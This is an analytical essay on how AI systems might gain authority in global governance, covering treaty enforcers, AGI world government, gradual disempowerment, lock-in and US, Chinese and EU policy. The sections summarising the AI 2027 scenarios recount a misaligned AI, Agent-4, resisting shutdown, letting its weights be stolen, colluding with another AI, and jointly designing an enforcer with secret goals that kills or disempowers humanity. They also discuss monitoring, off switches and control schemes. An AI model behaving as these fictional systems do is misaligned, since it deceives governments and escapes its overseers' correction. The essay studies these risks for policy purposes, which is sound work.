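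Governments still have to agree on the rules and on who may change them, however accurate the enforcer is. If the methane treaty sets a cap that favors the country with newer wells, perfect enforcement makes that advantage permanent. Governments may also find it harder to agree on a strict rule once they know that nobody will be able to bend it.

### A panel's view of the options

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) gives some evidence of which designs appeal to people who think about the subject. The organisation, an international network of futures researchers, ran a Delphi study in late 2023, in which participants could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. Participants rated how effective five models of governance would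 be for AGI.

| Model | People who rated it | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body working with narrow AI systems | 179 | 90 (50%) | 35 (20%) |
| UN agency for AGI, sharing tasks with other UN and trade bodies | 184 | 85 (46%) | 45 (24%) |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 187 | 84 (45%) | 46 (25%) |
| Most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 180 | 75 (42%) | 64 (36%) |
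| UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 78 (41%) | 49 (26%) |

The top model combines governments, companies, academics and civil-society groups with narrow AI systems, which have a more limited purpose than AGI. Each system would carry out one function and report back to people. The Millennium Project gives the model's score as 51%, the sum of two rounded figures, but the exact share is 50.3%. If eight of its supporters had chosen the middle option instead, the model would have come second. Even the nine-point gap between first and last place is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent random samples. The panel was not a random sample, since the organisation recruited it through its own contacts.

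Few participants disliked the model, which is its clearest strength. Those who did raised practical doubts. One compared the job of the body's human members to one person being responsible for all the world's air traffic control. Another thought narrow AI could at most supply well-defined indicators, because deciding whether an AGI has broken a rule may mean deciding whether it has violated an ethical principle.

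The participants also favored an off switch over continuous auditing. In a question about the design of a UN agency, 70% gave nine or ten out of ten to the ability, both human and automatic, to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. Only 29% rated continuous auditing through software inside every AGI that highly, the lowest share for any of the seven features.

The panel was judging AI systems as assistants to a human-run body. In the winning model, AI systems would advise people or administer narrow tasks, and none of the survey's options gave an AI system the final say. The Millennium Project later drew on the study for five scenarios set in 2035.

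### Consensus-1

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, have written two scenarios in which an AI system has final authority over a treaty. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has two endings. The forecasters aimed for predictive accuracy, though they later stressed that 2027 was only their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later.

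The endings split when OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its designers did not intend. In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials decides to keep using it for fear of losing to China. Agent-4 builds a successor that pursues Agent-4's goals. The American and Chinese systems then help their governments negotiate an end to an arms race, and jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty. Both countries replace their chips with ones that run only the treaty AI, while experts from each side watch. Because both systems that designed it are misaligned, Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between their goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

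In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and the company builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a very small group controls the world's most powerful AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sums up the earlier scenario's outcomes as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

In the race ending, both governments had lost control of their AI systems before they signed the treaty, so the treaty does not cause the disaster. But it does remove their remaining protection. While the two countries were rivals, each had a motive to look for faults in the other's AI, and each had computers that the other's AI did not run.

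The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) uses a similar device but reaches a different result. It changes two main premises by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors and having Agent-4 resist when the US government orders its shutdown. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, allies with the Chinese system Deep-2, and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen refuse the American alternative and begin using Agent-4. By December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 can threaten war and biological attack, though they estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%.

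They bargain instead with Elara-3, a largely aligned American system. The three agree to divide the resources of space, with 50% going to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4 and 25% to Elara-3, which acts for the United States and its allies. Then they design Consensus-1, publicly to enforce an AI arms-control treaty and secretly to enforce the division of space. Only the highest levels of the US government know about the secret purpose.

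The AI enforcer comes into use late in this scenario because it has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough suitable chips takes nearly a year. Until then, people enforce the treaty crudely, by shutting down about 90% of AI computing power, cutting the cables that make training possible in the rest, and stationing inspectors on site. While the economy suffers, the AI systems all advise their governments to keep to the treaty.

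Once in place, Consensus-1 works as an impartial arbiter. People survive and spread through the galaxy under a US-led world government, but they lose three-quarters of the space they might have reached. The better outcome depends on one of the designers being aligned and strong enough to bargain. The scenario's author attributes this assumption partly to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, found the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but added that similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

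The scenario is still a poor model of consent, because most governments sign the treaty without knowing the purpose of its enforcer. The AI systems that advise them helped write the secret terms. China's rulers learn too late that Deep-2 has betrayed them. A government in that position could protect itself only with advisers who did not depend on any of the three systems.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

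*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two countries check on each other. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can make, and trace existing chips through customer records and visits to large data centres. The planners estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries move these chips to licensed data centres, where each uses auditors and monitoring equipment to observe the other's activity. Both governments then raise a shared limit on AI ability at the same pace.

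The planners calculate that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of computing power would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which gives inspectors time to find it. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each year, they would have a 65% chance over ten years. To reach the 97% that the model requires for a very large prize, they would need about a 30% chance each year.

Part of the penalty for breaking the deal needs no judge. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the United States and China placing their new data centres where the rival could most easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side would destroy its own machines rather than let the other capture them. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

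For most of the 2030s, Plan A gives AI much less authority than Consensus-1 has. AI systems watch other AI systems inside the data centres, but they pass anything suspicious to human monitors. AI forecasters advise voters and politicians. States set the limits, and *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a body called the Consortium that decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use.

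That changes around 2040. Alexander writes that once people are very certain the AI systems are aligned, they hand over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, while humans keep the policy layer. Presidents would still make day-to-day decisions, but if one tried to launch nuclear weapons in a coup, the AI system in control of the missiles would refuse. The AI is a ruler over that one decision, since nobody can overturn its refusal. The summary calls the final handover by far the most speculative part of the scenario and notes that the planners confine it to an epilogue, so a reader could reject it and still support the inspections.

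Critics have focused on the politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that each side has reason to keep. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the ceilings and who inspects sites with military links. Alexander replies that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind. That is a better explanation of why China might accept a deal than of why the United States would offer one, and the scenario assumes a wise American government.

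Tom Davidson objects, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that the world would keep accumulating chips and unused algorithms while the treaty held. If it then broke down, the race to superintelligence would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed. A faster race adds little risk if a race is already 99% likely to cause extinction, but signing could make things much worse if the risk is 10% and a shortage of computing power would otherwise keep progress gradual. The planners' answer is the threat to destroy the data centres, so the plan depends heavily on both governments believing that threat in a crisis.

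### Who builds and maintains the enforcer

A shared enforcer has to satisfy two governments that expect each other to cheat. The natural response is to build it jointly, with engineers from each country checking the system for features that favour the other. Some of the groundwork exists. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers that examines what the two countries could verify. It shows that experts can work on the problem together, though their governments would have to share much more sensitive information.

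Building an AI together protects each country from the other's tricks, but the AI may still have a goal that neither intended. In AI 2027, the US and China both take part in the changeover to Consensus-1, and neither discovers that it has such a goal. Testing offers limited reassurance as long as models often classify their situation as a likely test, as current ones do.

Another option is for each country to build its own system and to punish only when both systems report a breach. If each system wrongly accuses 10% of honest states and their errors are independent, both will accuse an honest state only 1% of the time. But they will also miss more cheating. If each detects half of all cheating, both will detect it only a quarter of the time. With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 30, compliance is worthwhile only if both systems detect more than 25.75% of cheating, so the pair would fall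 short, although either system alone would have been good enough. If both countries trained their systems on similar data, the errors would often coincide, which would undo much of the protection against false accusations.

Control can also shift after the treaty enters into force, because whoever updates the software, supplies the chips or runs the sensors can change the results without amending the treaty. The criminal investigation into the agency that built Albania's AI minister concerns people in that position. Governments could require both sides to approve each update with a cryptographic key, but either side could then block an urgent repair, and would have a reason to if it benefited from the fault.

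### Vetoes, expiry dates and exit

A human veto is the simplest protection against a misaligned enforcer, but its effect depends on who holds it. If the accused state can veto its own penalty, punishment stops altogether. A panel from countries outside the dispute would do better, especially if it could cancel a penalty but not order one. The worst a faulty AI system could then do through the treaty is miss breaches. The panel would need its own evidence and a physical way to stop the penalty, because a vote alone would do little to stop Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips.

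An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but only if the system stops when people do nothing, for example because its licence to run lapses unless both governments renew it. A date that relies on the AI system to step down is only as reliable as the system's alignment, which was also the weakness of Goertzel's temporary AI nanny. But as any expiry date approaches, a state has less to lose from cheating, because the penalty may never arrive. Under an AI agreement, both sides would also reach that date with the stockpile of chips that worries Davidson.

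Human treaties often end. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Astral Codex Ten treats such failures as the main danger of moving too slowly under Plan A. But the ability to leave a treaty also protects the people bound by it, because it keeps the enforcer an administrator rather than a ruler.

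Easy exit weakens enforcement, however. A state that expects a ruling against it can withdraw first, so it risks only what it would forfeit by leaving. If that is a deposit of 5 instead of a penalty of 30, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to 67%. Drafters could require a larger deposit and a long notice period, during which inspections continue. For methane, a year's notice would probably be enough, because a year of leaks does limited damage. For an AI treaty, the notice period would have to be longer than the time the departing state needs to build a dangerous lead, and that time gets shorter as chips and algorithms improve.

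## AI authority that no treaty grants

The other two routes to AI authority, dominance by one project and gradual reliance, do not require governments to sign anything.

### From a lead in AI to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. The argument starts with the developers, who have to choose what the AGI will obey. The obvious option is to let the project's governing board decide whenever the written instructions are unclear or need changing. If alignment works, the board then controls the AGI and the later systems the project builds.

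The next step is an "intelligence explosion". AGI could do AI research, which would produce better AI, which would do the research even faster. If this went far enough, the project would have superintelligence before anyone else, and with it a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop rivals from developing their own superintelligence. The project could choose to give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

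The value of a lead depends first on the speed of progress. If AI ability, on some agreed measure, doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead of its rival is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, so a six-month lead would make the leader about three times as capable on that measure.

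Fast progress also has to last. If monthly doubling hit a bottleneck after three months, the leader would be eight times as capable for a while, but a rival on the same path would catch up nine months after the leader started. Progress must also stay concentrated in one project, because a project that needs other people's chips, electricity or factories at every stage has to keep bargaining with them. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but says only that the evidence cannot rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

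The weakest step in the argument is the one from capability to power. Software that is 64 times as capable does not by itself disarm a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Someone has to find the submarine or build weapons that make it irrelevant, and rivals can see large construction projects and have time to react.

### Who could stop the leader

The available checks depend on who owns the project.

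| Owner | Who could stop it | How | Why this might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private company | Its own government | By monitoring the company and seizing it, or threatening to | Officials notice too late or side with the company |
| One government | Other governments | By threatening war, or withholding chipmaking equipment, until they get access to the model | The leader doubts the threat or already has enough chips |
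| Several governments | Mostly the members themselves | By blocking one another's decisions | The members collude, or one of them holds most of the votes |

Forethought considers a private company the least likely of these owners to end up governing the world. But a government that seizes a company also gains its power, so the danger then comes from the government. Forethought expects a government to intervene in any case, probably hastily and without involving other countries.

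Restrictions on chipmaking equipment work slowly because chips already in data centres keep running. The restrictions would do little against an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months on existing hardware, but much more against one that required new data centres.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project plan for threats of military action, theft of its model and power grabs from within. Good security against military action and theft would protect the world from reckless attacks and thieves, but it would also remove two of the few ways other countries could prevent the project from dominating them.

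An AI company could gain power over foreign governments well before superintelligence exists. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes AI companies that could harm a whole country by denying it access to critical applications, much as a national strike would. A government that collected its taxes with one supplier's model might make large concessions to keep it. Carvalho notes that this power depends on how hard the leading models are to match. If a cheap substitute were only a few months behind, losing access would cause only minor disruption.

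### Temporary control by several governments

Forethought argues that because the first AGI project might become a world government, it is more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project, under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares. It also argues that countries outside the coalition should receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Forethought does not claim that this design is the best once all other risks are considered.

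A simple calculation supports the case for involving several governments. Forethought supposes that any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders had to agree, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' choices are independent, although all four would be tempted by the same power. It also assumes that the rules require all four countries to agree. If one country held a majority of the votes and a majority could decide, the chance would go back up to 20%.

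Forethought favours larger voting shares for larger countries, partly to make the arrangement acceptable to the United States. One vote per country would give each Icelander almost 900 times the voting power of each American. Forethought would fix the shares in advance because, after AGI, a country might create digital citizens to win votes. It admits that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion.

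The restriction to democracies is harder to defend. Forethought argues that the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy, and cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the likely members of a coalition, the figure was 31%. It adds that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people with a say by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one more. Counting in orders of magnitude makes the exclusion of more than seven billion people seem minor. Those people would also have to trust assurances that nobody could force the governing body to keep.

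Intelsat, an international satellite consortium that began under interim rules, is the model for a temporary agreement. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and the agreement took effect in 1973. Intelsat later faced competition from domestic and regional satellites and then from fibre-optic cables, and it became a private company in 2001. An AGI project with a decisive strategic advantage would have no competitors to weaken it, and its strongest member could refuse to renegotiate.

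*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes spreading ownership by letting people around the world invest in a leading AI company, within rules set by a government. This might be quicker to arrange than a new international organisation. It would spread profits more reliably than power, because the host government could still seize the company and most people own few shares in anything.

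### Rule through AI and rule by AI

If the board of an aligned AI project dominated the world, its members would rule through the AI, which would be an administrator with enormous reach. The members could change their minds, quarrel or die.

An AI would rule if it were misaligned and people could not correct it. It would also rule if the founders told it to enforce a constitution forever and refuse every later amendment, including their own. In that case, the AI would be doing what its designers intended. Less dramatically, an AI could rule in practice if a board approved whatever it recommended because the members could not judge the advice.

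One test is whether the board could give an order against the AI's advice and have it carried out. People outside the coalition might see little difference day to day. Carvalho warns that an AI oligarchy may not be much better than an AI catastrophe, but human oligarchs would at least need a habitable planet, and a misaligned AI might not.

### How people could lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that requires neither a dominant project nor an AI that seeks power. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. This dependence may matter more than elections, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it.

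AI could weaken each of the ways governments depend on people. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens than one that depends on their earnings. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government dares to order, and replacing them with AI could weaken that limit. Human officials and judges can soften a bad rule, but AI systems that write and interpret the law could make it too complex for people to contest. Each ministry would adopt AI because it was cheaper or better, and those that held back would fall behind.

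Countries that depend on oil revenue offer some evidence. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", whose governments rely less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to answer to them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. These two countries better illustrate how people can receive benefits without much say over who rules.

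Norway found oil too and remained a democracy, probably because its parliament, courts and tax system were already strong. This supports the paper's advice to tax AI early, while governments still need their citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people live on money the state collects from AI companies, the state gains leverage over them just as they lose leverage over it.

People could lose influence while growing richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they use "absolute disempowerment" for a world in which people cannot secure even basic needs. Most of the implications for global governance concern the relative kind, in which treaties might work better than they do now but governments could no longer redirect them.

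Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AGI could push free societies towards an overbearing state or towards one too weak to control companies and other groups that have AGI. A treaty would be worth little if a government that signed it could no longer control what happened on its territory.

### Reliance inside international bodies

International bodies have no citizens to tax and no army that might refuse orders. They depend on governments for money, experts and data, and to carry out decisions. Even a small state has some leverage if a treaty body needs its measurements. AI weakens that leverage when satellites can supply the data and software can do the experts' work. But a treaty body still needs human cooperation as long as people run the customs offices and ministries that carry out its decisions. International bodies could therefore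 rely completely on AI only after national governments had done something similar.

In the methane dispute, diplomats could start to rely on AI for drafting. Each delegation asks its AI system to prepare proposals, and the two systems exchange hundreds of versions overnight. By morning the diplomats have a text that both systems recommend. They can reject it, but they did not follow the bargaining and cannot tell which concessions were traded for which. If they reopen one clause, they may lose something their country needs in another.

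A delegation that worked this way might get better deals than one that didn't, and still drift from what its government wanted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that, in work generally, teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected the people's own values less and less. A foreign ministry would have trouble noticing the drift, because it would judge its delegation partly by the number of agreements it reached.

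Staff can lose control of the output without losing any skill. Suppose a treaty secretariat has two experts who each spend 1,600 hours a year checking cases, at two hours a case. Together they can check 1,600 cases a year, which is enough if the secretariat decides 1,000. If AI raises that number to 10,000, they can check only 16%, and the secretariat would need eleven more experts to check them all.

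*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions may come to see human deliberation as a burdensome delay and delegate more to AI systems. People would then get less practice at deliberation and eventually be unable to contest the results. In most treaty work, a government could recover this ability by training new experts, but training takes years, and the government may have only weeks to answer a ruling.

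AI systems would gain some of their authority through choices that nobody records as decisions, such as how to rank complaints. An appeal panel can review a ruling, but it is unlikely to hear about a complaint that software ranked too low for anyone to read. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI is becoming part of how states carry out their basic functions in ways that escape legal and political oversight.

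Rivalry makes it hard for governments to stop relying on AI. Suppose two foreign ministries are each deciding whether to keep slow human review of their negotiating positions. Each gets a benefit of 3 if both keep it and 2 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that ministry gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each ministry does better by dropping its review, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

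This problem is worse for armed forces because a slow response can lose a battle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep human control of their weapons. A country has reason to want this, since human officers can hesitate before starting a war by mistake. But each country would also gain a military advantage by secretly automating its own forces. Diplomats have an easier option, because two governments could agree to wait thirty days between finalizing a text and signing it, and either would know at once if the other had broken the rule.

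### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge. Owners of capital would still receive income from it after wages disappeared. The leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and they would be few enough to coordinate. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

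Coordination is easier when the two ministries negotiate year after year. If each would permanently drop its human review once the other did, both do best to keep it, provided they value next year's benefit at least half as much as this year's. But each has to be able to see whether the other is still reviewing anything, and a ministry can easily hide how it uses AI internally.

Leaders might also keep their titles but lose their power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king decides neither what it collects nor how the government spends the money. An AI system loyal to an institution could likewise protect the institution's interests and leave its nominal head with little to do. But British kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Their history suggests that rulers notice when they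 are losing power, even if, like these two, they fail to keep it.

This dispute matters less to most countries than it seems, because well over a hundred governments would lose their say even if a few leaders in Washington, Beijing and the AI companies stayed in control. In that case, people would rule through AI, much as if one project had become dominant.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI could do better by their own standards. This argument works well for a national government that can say what it wants. But an international body has nearly 200 member governments that want different things, so its AI cannot be aligned with all of them until they settle whose instructions count. They have usually failed to settle that on the questions that divide them most.

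A gradual problem leaves time to respond, and Davidson expects people to understand it better as it develops and to have AI's help in solving it. That depends on clear evidence of the problem appearing before the people who could fix it are gone. A ministry that has let its methane engineers go may discover the fault in the AI system when it is least able to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues add that limits on AI would need international coordination, because a country that alone kept people in charge could fall behind. Governments would then be seeking a remedy through the same bodies that had grown dependent on AI.

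Gradual disempowerment also seems to require AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power but badly enough to keep failing people for years. Davidson doubts that this middle state would last, since millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or go badly wrong. He finds one version more convincing, in which about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and poor alignment persists because customers prefer and pay for systems that flatter them and play down the danger.

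Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions now strike for limits on AI. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and power looms did spread despite it. This history is stronger evidence that the path to AI authority will be violent or uneven than that people will stay in control.

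Differences between countries are a more serious obstacle to international bodies relying on AI. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ. A body that decides by consensus may have to move at the pace of the member that insists on human review. Bureaucratic habit slows adoption further. Bullock and colleagues cite a tax department whose AI system correctly identified fraudulent firms, but whose staff acted on the warnings slowly and inconsistently because they had no procedure for them.

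### How AI authority could last

A state of affairs is locked in when it becomes very hard to reverse. *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that connects lock-in to Bostrom's singleton. Under this definition, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they never change, because no other power can replace them.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If an institution's risk of collapse is the same every year, that risk must be below about one in 1,400 for the institution to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. For a million years, it must be below about one in 1.4 million.

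Human regimes have fallen because foreigners invaded, rulers died, new technology changed people's values, or soldiers and officials changed sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AI-run world government could avoid all of these. It would have no foreign enemies. AI systems do not age, and loyal ones could do the work of every soldier and official. With a large enough lead, the government could stop anyone from using a new technology to overtake it.

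The institution would need to remember its goals exactly. Writing preserves a founder's words but not what the founder would have said about a new problem. AGI could preserve a mind that had studied the founders' views in detail, which the institution could consult in hard cases. Storing copies in many places protects against accidents. If each copy of a record has an independent 1% chance of error, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%.

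It would also have to keep its AI systems loyal as they learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting systems often to a tested state, having less-exposed copies supervise the others, and letting many systems vote on difficult questions. Voting removes random errors, but not flaws that every copy shares. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of this part of the argument than of the parts about storage and military dominance.

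A government might secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to find ways to last for centuries, so no one would have to decide on a million years at the start. Leaders would have selfish reasons to begin, because they might otherwise face several upheavals in a single lifetime if AI made political and technological change much faster.

Holden Karnofsky had earlier named lock-in as a weak point in his case that this century could be the most important in history, calling his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but it mainly covers what would be feasible, with little on how likely anyone is to try. It also assumes a solution to alignment and an institution with no serious rival.

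Gradual reliance would last because it is expensive for one country to leave by itself. Railway gauges persist for the same reason. Before the Civil War, the United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges, according to Jedlička, and the Union's victory helped make one of them standard. Once most lines share a gauge, a company that prefers another cannot run its trains on them. Similarly, if sixty countries traded gas on certificates from one AI system, a country that left would lose its customers, even if all sixty governments disliked the system.

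Those sixty governments could still leave the system together. This kind of lock-in is weaker than a dominant project's, because nobody would be guarding the system as such a project would guard its rule.

### What could still undo it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Whether people can regain control therefore depends on what means they still have when they decide they want it back.

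The best time to act against a dominant project is before its advantage is complete, while foreign threats and theft of the model can still restore a balance of power. Afterwards, the main threats to the project are internal. Members of the coalition could fall out, or the AI could have a flaw that its makers missed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about computer security, since a single hack could do worldwide damage if one institution ran everything. Among outside rivals, they still worry mainly about alien civilisations.

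The founders could also deliberately include a way to change the arrangement later. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that would be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote. The AI would have to obey a vote to remove it, and voters would need information the AI did not control.

Gradual reliance is easier to reverse, provided governments keep the experts and sensors they would need anyway to check an AI administrator. They could also run the treaty without AI for a week each year to find out what no longer works. Such precautions look wasteful until something fails, so finance ministries will want to cut them. An early failure might help protect their funding. If the methane system broke down while governments still employed people who remembered the old procedure, those people could take over within days. Ten years later, governments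 might have to hire people who had never done the job.

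## Competition over AI rules and standards

Governments compete both to write the rules for AI and to sell the systems those rules cover. As of late 2026, the United States promotes its AI exports and rejects international control, China has founded its own organisation, the European Union relies on law, and the United Nations provides scientific reports and a forum for discussion. This competition over how to govern AI could also change how large a role AI systems play in governing.

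### The American programme

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The US government prefers to spread American technology, and a July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program to promote packages of it to foreign governments and companies. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade, wants the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

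The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover five layers: hardware, data, models, security and applications. Its examples of applications include law, defence and government administration. US owners must normally hold at least 51% of any company whose model is in the package. Companies from a "country of concern", a category that includes China, may not join even as local subcontractors. In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its own country, so the programme would not help it become a regional rival.

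Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages on 16 November, and US diplomats will offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu". The government now calls the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", but the packages contain present-day AI.

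Washington also restricts sales of American chips abroad. A rule of 15 November aims to stop customers in restricted countries from using the chips remotely through data centres elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). They are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

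### China's organisation and its export list

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia among the founders, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 37.

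The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation on AI and its global governance. When China proposed the body in 2025, a foreign ministry official said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China's announcements mention no power to inspect or punish members.

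China Economic Review describes WAICO as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. China says the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. That is a small number for so many countries, but some of their officials would get their first AI training from China.

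China is also tightening its controls on AI exports. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

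The draft would restrict companies from deploying listed models abroad, but it would not stop foreigners from using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. A foreign government ministry could therefore easily use a listed model on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can alter it or cut off access. Running the model on its own machines would give the ministry more control but could require Chinese approval.

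### European law and the United Nations

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these efforts that consists mainly of binding law. It took effect in stages from August 2024 and covers companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU. Its "high-risk" category includes systems that help judges apply the law to facts, and systems that do similar work in arbitration. Developers must design these so that people can oversee them and override their output. A company selling an AI arbitrator in the EU would have to build in this human oversight, and might find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere.

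The EU has struggled to keep to its timetable for regulating AI. Rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them until December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that the AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend. The EU also has to regulate AI that mostly comes from elsewhere.

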